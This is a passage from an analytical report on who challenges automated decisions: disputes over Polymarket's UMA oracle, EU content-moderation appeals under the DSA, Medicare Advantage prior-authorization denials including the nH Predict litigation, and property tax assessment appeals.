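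In August 2025 UMA approved the oracle version that V4 uses. The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) reports that the initial list of approved proposers had 37 addresses. They belonged to employees of Polymarket and Risk Labs, the organisation behind UMA, and to users who had made more than 20 proposals with over 95% accuracy. Other users can ask an approved proposer to submit an answer, and anyone may still dispute an answer.

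UMA said the change would reduce careless and premature proposals, which cost newcomers their bonds and took up the time of several hundred voters. Critics said Polymarket was giving a public role to a small group, and that clearer market rules would have prevented more disputes.

UMA's figures partly support its case. Over the previous three months, qualifying addresses had made 96% of all proposals and been right 99.7% of the time, while other proposers had been right 85.8% of the time. The other proposers made 4% of the proposals but about two thirds of the incorrect ones. If the qualifying addresses had made every proposal at their usual accuracy, the share of incorrect proposals would have fallen from about 0.86% to 0.3%, close to the 0.26% dispute rate on V4.

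One explanation for the decline is that experienced proposers make fewer mistakes. This is plausible, particularly for premature answers, which a proposer can avoid by waiting. But UMA's accuracy figures cover settled proposals, and if UMA compared each proposal with the final result, it counted unnoticed errors as correct answers. Familiar proposers would then have the same excellent record if challengers had paid less attention to them.

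The questions may also have become easier. V3.1 let anyone propose answers, as V2 did, so the approved list can't explain why its dispute rate was 0.8% rather than 2.6%. Jia and colleagues count about 357,000 sports markets and 243,000 cryptocurrency markets, compared with 47,000 on politics, and most of the cryptocurrency markets are on whether a price will reach a certain level or range. As Polymarket opens more markets with easy questions like these, the dispute rate will fall even if proposers are no more careful.

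A third possibility is that fewer people are checking. Suppose every wrong answer drew a successful dispute, so that the dispute rate equalled the error rate. With a $375 reward, someone who was always first to object would then have earned an average of nearly $10 per V2 answer checked, and about $1 per V4 answer. After the change, a stranger who needs five minutes of human work per check would no longer make a profit. People who lured newcomers into bad proposals also lost most of their targets. If checking did decline as a result, more of the remaining errors would get through, and the dispute rate would fall further.

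Better proposers probably explain a good part of the drop, since many disputes are about premature answers. It is hard to say more from the V4 data because Nechepurenko could not establish which questions were restricted to approved proposers. In September 2025, 87 addresses proposed answers on V4, more than twice the number on the initial list, so either the list grew or the restriction did not apply to every question.

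The new arrangement also relies heavily on a few proposers. One address made more than 12,000 proposals in November, 45% of the total. If its owner misunderstands a rule that appears in many markets, they will repeat the error in all of them, and challengers who have learned to trust that address may be slow to notice.

### Whether challengers can trust the voters

Challengers who find a real error still have to persuade UMA's token holders, who may have bets of their own. Polymarket calls these voters "an impartial arbiter" on its website, according to Barron's. Osipovich and Kessler (2026) investigated that description for The Wall Street Journal in *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*. According to Chepkova's account, they found that at least 60% of active UMA voters have links to Polymarket accounts, and that at least one voter had money on the result in about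 one in five disputes. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power. Bloomberg found, according to Briefs, that nine anonymous wallets had outsized control over disputed markets.

A voter with a bet may still vote honestly, and a small holder's vote changes little, so such conflicts probably affect the result in at most one in five disputes. But challengers can't easily tell which ones. Suppose someone who has found a real error wins 90% of the time before neutral voters and 40% of the time when a powerful voter has money on the wrong answer. If one dispute in five has such a voter, the challenger's chance of winning falls to 80%, and the average profit on a $750 bond falls from about $263 to $150. The challenger then needs to find almost twice as many errors to cover the same checking costs.

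One voter, known as Scout, admitted that he regularly voted on markets in which he held positions. A group called UMA.rocks removed him over allegations of market manipulation. He defended the practice to the Journal, arguing that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". He has a point, since the people who understand a market's rules best are often those who trade in it. But paying other people to learn the rules might not cost much. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, rewards of about $480 per market, which a single forfeited bond would cover, were enough to attract the necessary voting stake in 99% of the disputed markets that could be secured, even when a check cost each voter $4 on average.

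Voters who control many votes can also influence a market before the vote ends. On the evening of 29 March 2026, Polymarket's odds that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had spoken rose as high as 96.5% without fresh news of a conversation. Barron's links the rise to a Discord message in which someone who controlled roughly 10% of UMA's votes announced a "Yes" vote. Two UMA voters held positions in that market. A challenger who believed the answer was "No" would have had to consider the Discord voter's opinion as well as the evidence.

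The Ukraine minerals market of March 2025, described earlier, is the clearest case of a challenger who was right and lost. Polymarket called the episode an "unprecedented" attack by a large UMA holder, according to the headline of a news report that Liu and colleagues cite. UMA's rules define the winning vote as the correct answer, so a challenger who loses to a manipulated vote cannot appeal within the system.

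UMA mainly replies that its token holders have "economic skin in the game", because their tokens will lose value if they corrupt the oracle and people stop trusting it. Liu and colleagues object that this loss is not tied to what an attacker can win in a particular market, and that it does nothing for cheated traders. They compared the money at stake in 3,029 disputed markets with the value of the tokens that UMA's voters had staked at the time. In 24 of these markets, an attacker could have won more than the value of the stake needed to control the vote.

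These 24 markets are less than 1% of the total, and the comparison exaggerates what an attacker could gain because it assumes that one person would collect everything at stake. It may also exaggerate the cost of an attack. UMA does not confiscate the stake of a majority that votes for a false answer, so an attacker would keep the tokens and could sell them for whatever they were still worth. But traders have the most reason to dispute a wrong answer in the markets with the most money, and the vote protects them least in those markets.

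A dispute in June 2026 shows that it can be hard to tell whether the voters were wrong. The market asked whether Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May. On 1 June the company disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May. Challengers disputed two proposals of "No", and the question went to a vote. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) sets out the arguments. Traders who had bet on "Yes" said that, under the rules, what mattered was when the sale took place, and the company's filing gave the dates. Polymarket told voters that nobody had confirmed a sale before the deadline and that "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's timeframe does not qualify."

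While the vote was pending, "Yes" tokens traded at 12 cents, so traders put the chance of winning at roughly 12%. At those odds, a dispute was worthwhile only for someone who stood to gain more than about $5,100 from a "Yes" result. Someone with no stake in the result had no financial reason to challenge, even if they were sure that the sale counted. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that 98.6% of the voting power backed "No". Two versions of the same market with later deadlines, 30 June and 31 December, settled as "Yes" without a dispute, so nobody was contesting the sale itself.

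Polymarket can't overrule UMA's voters, but its clarifications can change what a challenger is risking money on. Nechepurenko found 1,549 official clarifications, affecting 1,350 questions. Most came before anyone had proposed an answer, which helps challengers because they know the rules before they post a bond. In 99 cases, however, the clarification came after a reset but before the next proposal, and in 60 cases it came after a proposal in the later round.

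In July 2026 two investors sued Polymarket over the Strategy market (Haberler, 2026, *Polymarket'in kararı iki yatırımcıyı mahkemeye taşıdı*). They argue that Polymarket settled the market wrongly because Strategy had disclosed the sale in an official filing. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) describes a suit, apparently the same one, which alleges that Polymarket's way of establishing the truth is open to manipulation. Traders can thus still object after the vote by suing, but a lawsuit costs far more than a $750 bond, so it is realistic only for people who lost a great deal.

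## Who appeals content-moderation decisions?

A trader who disputes an answer on Polymarket risks $750, but a Facebook user whose post is removed can appeal for free. Appeals on social media are correspondingly common. According to platform filings collected in Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, TikTok handled about as many user complaints every 75 minutes in the second half of 2025 as there had been disputes over Polymarket's answers in total by September 2026.

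### From a removed post to a court

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that removes a post, hides it from other people's feeds or suspends an account must send the user a statement of reasons. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the DSA's public database of these statements describes them as a tool for understanding and potentially challenging a decision. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform, which must review the complaint free of charge and can't rely on software alone to decide it.

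A user who is still unhappy can go to a certified out-of-court body. The DSA requires these bodies to charge users nothing or a nominal fee. The platform pays the body's fees if the user wins, and a user who loses has to cover the platform's costs only if they clearly acted in bad faith. The body's decision does not bind the platform. Users can also sue, at the ordinary cost of a lawsuit.

Users post no bond, but the DSA lets platforms penalize people who often file baseless complaints by suspending the processing of their complaints. According to Maynard, the largest platforms imposed 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, of which YouTube imposed 1.52 million. They suspended only 438 people for filing baseless reports about other users' content.

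Many of these appeals challenge decisions made by software. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), automation accounted for 81% of the 23.8 million posts, comments and similar items that Facebook removed in the EU in the first half of 2025, and 97% of the 108.7 million accounts it closed. The figures for Instagram were 86% and 92% (Meta, 2025). The share varies widely by rule. On Facebook, automation accounted for 99% of removals for spam but only 15% for bullying and 11% for violence and incitement. The software ranges from simple limits on how fast users can post to AI models that classify text and images.

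### How many decisions people appeal

The European Commission's total of 165 million appeals covers the whole period since the DSA took effect, but its count of out-of-court disputes covers only six months, so the two can't be compared directly. The Commission also doesn't say how many decisions the platforms made, which is needed to calculate a challenge rate.

The challenge rate on the eight largest social media platforms in the EU was roughly 6% in the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, counted 630 million statements of reasons from these platforms. TikTok, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Snapchat reported about 37.9 million complaints in the same months, and the other three platforms probably added few. The platforms reversed roughly 13 million decisions after complaints, or 2% of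 all the decisions they made.

The true rate for people whose own posts or accounts were affected is probably lower, because some complaints came from users who wanted other people's posts removed. The number of decisions is also uncertain, because Trujillo and colleagues found problems in every platform's data. X, for example, submitted almost no statements for the first 56 days and then took a median of 31 days to report a decision.

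Meta's reports give figures for different types of decision. The rates below are for the EU in the first half of 2025. They are approximate because some appeals concern decisions made before January.

| Decision | Number | Challenge rate | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook content removed | 23.8 million | 9.5% | 35% |
| Instagram content removed | 14.3 million | 10.4% | 37% |
| Facebook accounts closed | 108.7 million | 3.5% | 23% |
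| Instagram accounts closed | 43.7 million | 27% | 39% |
| Facebook Marketplace listings removed | 10.1 million | 1.4% | 8% |
| Facebook posts demoted after a fact-check | 9.0 million | 2.3% | 4% |

People who lose an Instagram account appeal far more often than people who lose a post, as we would expect if they have more at stake. Facebook closes many more accounts, nearly all under its account integrity rules, which cover fake accounts. The appeal rate there is low, perhaps because someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each closure.

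The differences in appeal rates between Facebook's rules are harder to explain by the idea that people appeal when they expect to win. Users appealed 23% of removals for bullying and 21% of those for hateful conduct, but won only 17% and 12% of those appeals. They appealed 14% of removals for nudity and won 55% of those appeals. They appealed under 3% of removals for cybersecurity violations and won 94% of those appeals.

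Shavell's theory of appeals suggests that appealing on Facebook takes too little effort to deter people with bad cases. People who feel strongly about what they wrote will therefore appeal whether or not it broke the rules. But if a filter mistakenly blocks a shop owner's link, the owner may just post another one instead of appealing.

Overturn rates also vary widely between companies. In the second half of 2025, YouTube reversed 9.6% of the decisions that users challenged, TikTok 46% and the online retailer SHEIN 93.5%. A high rate can mean that a platform makes many mistakes, that its users appeal only strong cases, or that it grants appeals readily, and the reports don't distinguish between these explanations.

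### Authors and reporters

If a platform wrongly removes a post, the author receives a notice and usually wants the post back. If it wrongly leaves a post up, the author is satisfied, and a correction depends on someone else seeing the post, recognising that it breaks the rules, and reporting it. If the platform rejects the report, the reporter has to care enough to appeal.

People who report a post often gain little from getting it removed. Someone the post insults or defrauds may gain a lot, but a passing reader gains only the knowledge that it is gone. Some posts may never reach anyone who objects, such as an antisemitic joke in a group whose members all enjoy it.

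In the first half of 2025, authors on Facebook filed 2.25 million appeals against the removal of their content, and reporters filed 1.94 million against decisions to leave content up. These numbers are similar, but authors won 35% of the time and reporters only 10%. On Instagram, authors filed 1.49 million appeals and reporters 515,000, with success rates of 37% and 8%.

Suppose an appeal takes one minute, which is worth 20 cents at $12 an hour. At Facebook's success rates, appealing is worthwhile for an author who values the post at more than 57 cents, and for a reporter who values its removal at more than about $2. Many authors would value their post at well over 57 cents, but a stranger who comes across someone else's post may not value its removal at $2.

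A fair comparison also needs the number of decisions that each group could have appealed. Meta doesn't publish this number for most reports, but it does for notices alleging that content is illegal. Users sent 653,888 of these notices about Facebook, and about 527,000 led to no removal or restriction. Reporters filed 6,296 appeals on legal grounds, a challenge rate of about 1.2%, compared with 9.5% for authors. Reporters won 43% of these appeals.

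The gap is much larger on Tumblr. In the second half of 2025, its owner Automattic received more than 8,000 appeals from users about their own posts and accounts, and 153 from people who had reported content. It classed 144 of those 153 as invalid because they were new reports rather than challenges to an earlier decision. Of the nine valid appeals, one succeeded.

People who report content on Facebook may appeal so much more because Meta offers them another review when it tells them the content is staying up. The German online workers described earlier also volunteered in large numbers when the platform asked them directly. An offer like this makes appealing easier, but it can't make people care about the result.

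The chance that the initial report succeeds also matters. In a test in January and February 2026, the ADL, a Jewish civil rights organisation, reported 253 accounts and posts through Instagram's ordinary system, and Instagram removed 7% of them, according to Israel National News. According to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue*, Meta replied that over two thirds were gone before the ADL published its results, and that some of the others didn't break its rules. Even if Meta is right, the people who reported this content would mostly have learned that reporting doesn't work.

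### What an outside body finds

Appeals Centre Europe is a certified out-of-court body that handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. It charges users nothing. Its *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 records more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. The centre had decided nearly 10,300 by the end of March.

In 7,378 of these cases, or 72%, the platform did not supply the content. The centre then made a "default decision" for the user without judging whether the platform had been right. It examined the content in the other 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 59% of them. Users won 88% of all cases if defaults are included, mostly because platforms did not supply the content.

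| What the user disputed | Eligible disputes | Default decisions | Decisions after review | Platform overturned on review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account suspension | about 5,500 | about 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Removal of the user's content | about 2,000 | about 1,200 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Decision to leave content up | about 4,800 | about 1,100 | over 2,100 | 63% |

People who lost an account had the most to gain from a ruling on substance but almost never got one. Meta supplied the content for fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible account disputes. When a post is still online, the centre can follow the link and review it even if the platform doesn't respond. As a result, about three quarters of its rulings on substance concern content that platforms left up.

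Platforms give several reasons for withholding content. In some cases, they told the centre they couldn't find it. In 2025, YouTube argued that the centre lacked adequate privacy safeguards (Courthouse News, *EU watchdog overturns social media giants in most user appeals*, 2025). It has since signed a data-sharing agreement. A platform that sends nothing loses the case but doesn't have to restore the account. The centre says it receives messages from frustrated users every week.

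Defaults probably also explain much of the 85.5% success rate that Maynard calculates for all out-of-court disputes decided in the second half of 2025. Maynard suggests that stronger cases may survive to this stage, or that platforms' internal reviews may favour the platforms too much. Both are possible, but the filings don't separate defaults from rulings on substance. According to the filings, users submitted 14,989 disputes to out-of-court bodies in those six months, only about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided internally.

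Individuals mostly challenge decisions about their own accounts and posts, while organisations file a large part of the disputes about posts left up. Three civil society groups, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, submitted over 1,000 of the disputes the centre reviewed, which made up close to half of its rulings on posts left up. The centre overturned the platform's decision in 68% of the three groups' cases, and in 84% of those from the Slovak group, digiQ. DigiQ's cases mostly involved hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that platforms had never assessed.

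Unlike ordinary users who report posts, these groups use the rulings as evidence of wider problems, so they have a reason to file disputes even though the rulings rarely get a post removed. Of about 1,000 decisions, the centre knows of only a handful that platforms have carried out. After a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray, the organisation Vigilia Tech submitted hundreds of disputes about racist posts on Instagram. The centre ruled against Meta in all 20 that it had reviewed by the time of its report, but several of the posts stayed online.

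The 63% overturn rate therefore comes largely from cases that specialists chose, and is weak evidence about the average post that a platform declines to remove. But it suggests that Facebook's internal reviews may reject many well-founded reports.

### How design changes who appeals

Facebook and Instagram, which have the same owner, offer the clearest sign that design affects how often users appeal. In the first half of 2025, Facebook demoted about 497,000 items in the EU for nudity or sexual activity, meaning it showed them to fewer people. Users filed 86,405 appeals, a challenge rate of 17%. Instagram demoted 1.85 million items for the same reason and received 489 appeals, or 0.03%. Just over half of the appeals on each app succeeded.

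The 600-fold gap more likely exists because many Instagram users never learn that their post was demoted, or can't easily find a way to appeal, than because they care 600 times less. Unlike a removed post, a demoted one looks the same to its author. Some of the gap may also be due to Instagram's practice of demoting a post only in the feed of the person who reported it, which gives the author little to complain about.

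Users must also know that an outside body exists. Appeals Centre Europe's first *Transparency Report* (2025) called such bodies "Europe's best-kept secret", because many platforms weren't telling users about them. According to Courthouse News, Meta makes outside appeals easier to find than other platforms do. TikTok users filed about as many internal complaints in the second half of 2025 as Facebook and Instagram users combined. Yet over the year to March 2026, the centre received nearly six times as many eligible disputes about Meta's two apps as about TikTok. Meta's clearer signposting is probably only part of the reason, since account suspensions make up almost half of the Meta disputes.

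In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram don't let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*). According to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, users could not add an explanation or evidence to an appeal. This makes a justified appeal less likely to succeed, because a user who posted a slur in order to condemn it, for example, can't explain that.

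The Commission also found that the screens for reporting illegal content had unnecessary steps and deceptive design ("dark patterns") that could confuse and discourage people. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta denies breaking the law. If the Commission is right, these screens make reporting harder for the people who already have the least to gain from it.

Some people who report content never appeal because the platform doesn't tell them what it decided or what they can do next. KPMG compared the audits that the DSA requires and found that auditors gave negative opinions on the duty to provide this information more often than on any other, in 43% of the audit reports.

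Others may not know which type of complaint to make. Trujillo and colleagues cite research showing that the DSA's reporting process often asks users without legal training to classify content under the law. This choice also affects where they can appeal. HateAid (2025), a German organisation that tested the process with real reports, sent only two cases to Appeals Centre Europe because the centre checks only whether content breaks a platform's rules, not whether it is illegal.

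Much less is known about the people who appeal. Platforms publish how many appeals they receive but not who files them, and the DSA's database contains no personal information. One small clue is that the share of automated removals Facebook later reversed varied by language, from 6% for Slovenian to 23% for Italian and 25% for Maltese. The software may make more mistakes in some languages, or speakers of those languages may appeal more often.

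### Meta's decision to wait for reports

In January 2025 Meta decided to keep using software to look for illegal content and the most serious violations, but generally to wait for a user report before acting on less severe ones. Catching many errors therefore depends on reporters, who are less likely than authors to pursue a case.

Meta argued that its software removed too much. Meta was removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that 10% to 20% of those removals may have been mistakes. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that scanning for every violation had led to "too many mistakes", as quoted in EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. The free-speech group FIRE welcomed the change. EFF, a digital rights organisation, thought that less automation and more staff for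 appeals were good ideas in theory, but it opposed Meta's simultaneous changes to its hate-speech rules.

Meta reported making half as many moderation mistakes in the United States in the first quarter of 2025 as in the previous quarter, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. Appeals and restorations also fell.

This is partly because a company that removes half as much content makes half as many wrongful removals even if its judgement is no better, as Social Media Today also notes. But accuracy seems to have improved too. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the figures at about 91% and 92% by the middle of 2026. The comparison is approximate because these are worldwide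 averages and the 2024 estimate left out large spam attacks.

None of those figures include posts that Meta should have removed but didn't. The critics' evidence on this comes mainly from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026) summarises the group's study. In the six months after the change, Meta's automatic removals fell from 35 million to 17.2 million, while user reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million.

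Some of the 17.8 million removals that Meta stopped making would have been mistakes, and others would have taken down posts that its new rules allow. But even if only half would have been justified, Meta left up nearly 9 million posts that broke its rules, while users filed only 500,000 more reports. User reports evidently did not replace the software's work.

The group also used AI models to classify nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives. Threats of violence rose from 1,800 in the six months before the change to 7,600 in the six months after it, and hateful comments rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000. The total number of comments also grew, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, partly because Meta had begun to recommend more political content. Threats and hateful comments therefore rose less as a share of all comments than they did in number.

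| Type of comment | Per 10,000 comments before | Per 10,000 comments after |
|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 8 | 14 |
| Targeted hate | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 71 | 71 |

Threats and hate still became about two thirds more common per comment, a serious increase. It is less certain that the new policy caused it, because the study has no comparison group, the models' labels were right only about 79% of the time, and the political climate changed in the same months. Meta questioned the conclusions and said the prevalence of hate speech on its platforms was stable throughout 2025. The increase and Meta's claim of stability could both be true, since comments on politicians' pages are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook.

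Prevalence is Meta's estimate of how often people see content that breaks its rules. Meta checks a sample of content whether or not anyone has reported it, so the estimate can include violations that no user challenged. Prevalence has changed little since January 2025 for most types of content, but for violent and graphic content on Facebook it rose from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 to about 0.09% in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026.

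Meta gives several reasons for these increases, including world events and changes in how reviewers label the samples. It attributed part of the first rise to its own efforts to make fewer mistaken removals. The prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell in the first half of 2026, from 0.10%–0.11% to 0.07%–0.08%. Meta credits language models that closed gaps in enforcement, rather than an increase in user reports.

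## Who contests AI errors in health insurance, property tax and the courts?

When a private Medicare insurer refuses to approve a treatment, American patients appeal only slightly more often than Facebook users in the EU do when a post is removed, although the patients have far more at stake. Homeowners can contest the value that an assessor's model puts on their house, usually to save a few hundred dollars a year. When an AI system invents a precedent for a legal brief, the obvious challenger is the opposing lawyer, who is already paid to find fault with the brief.

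### Patients who don't appeal

Medicare Advantage is the private alternative to Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. Its insurers require prior authorization for many expensive services, meaning they must approve the treatment before they will pay for it. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, insurers denied 4.1 million requests in whole or in part in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, up from 7.5% in 2019, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

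That comes to about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals. The other 3.6 million denials stood because nobody appealed them, and it is hard to tell from the overturn rate how many of those were wrong.

KFF says the overturn rate may be high because insurers were wrong to deny requests or because doctors supplied missing documents on appeal. Insurers may also reverse a denial to protect a plan's public star rating, regardless of the merits. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and a loss there lowers the rating. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) points out that insurers expecting few appeals may prefer to reverse the denials that people contest.

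Newer figures look lower. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (which covers people on low incomes) and 43% on the federal marketplace for individual insurance. Only Medicare Advantage has the automatic outside review, which may partly explain its higher reversal rate.

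The apparent fall in Medicare Advantage's reversal rate on appeal, from 80.7% to 67%, may not be real. The 2025 figure covers only the largest insurers, with 69% of enrolment, and leaves out appeals of urgent requests. Because insurers had to publish only percentages, KFF weighted them by enrolment instead of by the number of appeals. If two insurers have equal enrolment, and one reverses its denials in 90% of 9,000 appeals while the other does so in 40% of 1,000, their combined rate is 85%, but weighting by enrolment gives 65%.

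### When the stakes are high

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) examined requests for care after a hospital stay. Its nursing facility sample covered June 2024 and included 19 insurers with about 86% of Medicare Advantage enrolment, according to PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians who work in such facilities. KFF compares the results with what traditional Medicare paid for an average stay in 2023.

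| Type of care | Average payment per stay | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | $43,000 | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | $24,000 | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | $16,000 | 12% | 18% | 95% |

People appealed more often when the care was more expensive, which fits the incentive argument. But they appealed least often where they were almost certain to win. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* concludes that some patients were initially denied necessary nursing care, and that the unappealed denials are also a concern.

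The effort of appealing can't fully explain why 82% of nursing-facility denials went unchallenged. For a family that would otherwise pay $16,000 for the stay, an appeal that takes $500 worth of effort is worthwhile if it has more than about a 3% chance of success. Many families probably don't see $16,000 at stake, because they could never pay that amount and the patient will go home instead. Others may agree with the insurer or not know that they can appeal.

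Illness also makes it harder to appeal. A person recovering from a stroke may be unable to collect medical records, and the benefit of rehabilitation may shrink with every day of waiting. An initial denial delayed care by five to six days on average, according to KFF, and many patients owe a daily charge for their hospital bed in the meantime. In KFF's earlier surveys, a quarter of insured adults had trouble understanding terms their insurer used. Just as the $750 bond on Polymarket excludes people without savings, the appeal process excludes people who lack the energy to pursue it, and they are often the ones who most need the treatment.

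Because so few patients appeal, the threat of reversal also does less to keep insurers careful. If an insurer wrongly denies $16,000 stays, and patients appeal and win at the rates in the table, about 17% of the denials are reversed. The insurer keeps an average of $13,300 per denial, minus the cost of handling appeals and any cheaper care it pays for instead. An insurer whose software makes this mistake therefore loses little money by leaving it uncorrected, though this is not evidence that insurers deny care on purpose.

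### What doctors gain by appealing

Doctors and hospitals can appeal a denial on the patient's behalf, and they are better at it than patients are. They hold the records, know which document was missing, and have often dealt with the same insurer before.

Providers' reasons for appealing depend on who gets paid for the treatment. If a clinic would make $2,000 by giving the treatment itself, an appeal that takes $100 worth of its time covers its cost at a 5% chance of success. A doctor who refers the patient elsewhere for a scan earns nothing from a successful appeal, so the motive has to be concern for the patient. A hospital that receives a fixed sum for a stay loses money for as long as a patient waits there for a nursing-home place, which gives it a financial reason to appeal when an insurer refuses to cover that place.

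In traditional Medicare, the provider's interest may affect how often denials are appealed. The program requires prior authorization for only a few services, including regular non-emergency ambulance trips. KFF found that 19.6% of ambulance denials were appealed in 2022, compared with only 1.5% of denials for certain medical equipment, even though 64% of equipment appeals succeeded and 26% of ambulance appeals did. An ambulance company may lose months of trips with the same patient, whereas a supplier may have much less to gain from one piece of equipment. The data don't show who filed the appeals, so this is only a plausible explanation.

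Appeal rates also differ between insurers. In Medicare Advantage, they ranged from 1.6% of denials at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. Kaiser runs its own hospitals and contracts with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors may settle disagreements before a formal denial, or have less reason to fight one. Kaiser also had the lowest overturn rate in KFF's analysis, at 51%.

### What is known about AI's role

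None of these figures separate denials that involved AI from those that didn't. Insurers don't have to report this, although a bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage plans to disclose how many requests they approve or deny using technology such as AI. Since January 2026, the government has been testing AI for prior authorization of selected services in traditional Medicare in six states.

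The best-known dispute is about nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing them with similar past patients. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the family of Gene Lokken and other UnitedHealth customers allege that the company used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement to refuse or cut short nursing care. They also allege that it told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length and disciplined those who didn't.

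The complaint bases its 90% error rate for the program on the share of denials reversed on appeal. But appealed denials aren't a random sample of all denials, and a reversal doesn't show that the program made the original decision. The complaint also alleges that UnitedHealth relied on only about 0.2% of policyholders appealing. It cites a KFF study of marketplace plans for that number, although the case concerns Medicare Advantage, for which KFF's figure is 11.5%, more than 50 times as high. Barrows, Hagood and colleagues' *Class Action Complaint* (2024) against Humana, another insurer, repeats the 0.2% figure.

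UnitedHealth gives a very different account in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). It says that only doctors can deny coverage and that they do so without relying on nH Predict. It says that other staff use the program to plan discharges and schedule reviews of a patient's progress, and that they stopped using it for prior authorization in May 2023.

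If so, nH Predict can't have caused what the inspector general found a year later. In June 2024 naviHealth handled half of all requests for admission to a nursing facility and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% where insurers reviewed requests themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's denials that patients appealed. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its own, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Something was going badly wrong with these decisions, but the figures don't show whether the cause was software, training or missing paperwork.

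No court has yet decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed most of the Lokken claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It let two contract claims proceed because UnitedHealth had promised in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The same court's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the program's design and purpose, but not its source code, and left the question of the program's role for later. That order also cites a Senate report which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth began using both at the same time, the increase can't be attributed to the program itself. The case should be ready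 for trial around December 2027, according to the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026).

The 2025 ruling bears on why patients give up. Patients normally have to finish Medicare's appeals process before they can sue, and none of these patients had. The judge waived the requirement, partly because the patients alleged that UnitedHealth answered each successful appeal with a new denial. At this stage of the case, he had to assume the allegation was true and did not decide whether it was.

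If the allegation is right, a successful appeal helps a patient much less than it seems to. Suppose a patient needs another 20 days of care and each successful appeal secures only five. The patient then has to win four appeals in a row. If each has an 80% chance of success, the patient has about a 41% chance of getting all 20 days.

### Homeowners and the assessor's model

Homeowners are usually healthier than patients and have more time. Local governments in the United States tax houses on their estimated value, which assessors generally calculate with a statistical model of recent sales, not by inspecting every house. The model misses problems such as a leaking roof or a noisy road, but the owner knows about them and can appeal, often using the sale prices of similar houses as evidence.

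The errors fall unevenly. In *The Assessment Gap* (2022), the economists Carlos Avenancio-León and Troup Howard combined data on 118 million homes with the boundaries of 75,000 taxing bodies, and compared assessed values with market prices. Within the same tax jurisdiction, where owners face the same tax rates and receive the same services, Black and Hispanic residents bore a 10% to 13% higher tax burden than white residents. Just over half of the gap arose between neighbourhoods, because assessments respond less than market prices do to what a neighbourhood is like. If a model gives too little weight to features that depress prices in a mostly Black area, it overvalues the whole area.

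Appeals in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, added to the inequality that the valuations had created, even though overvalued owners have the most to gain from appealing. Avenancio-León and Howard found that minority homeowners there were less likely to appeal, less likely to win if they did, and typically received a smaller reduction when they won.

This can happen even if every successful appeal is justified. Suppose a town has 1,000 houses, each worth $300,000, and needs to raise $3 million. Its model values half of the houses at $330,000 and half at $270,000, so at a tax rate of 1% the owners pay $3,300 or $2,700. Then 100 owners of overvalued houses appeal and get the correct value. The town still needs $3 million, so the rate rises to 1.01%.

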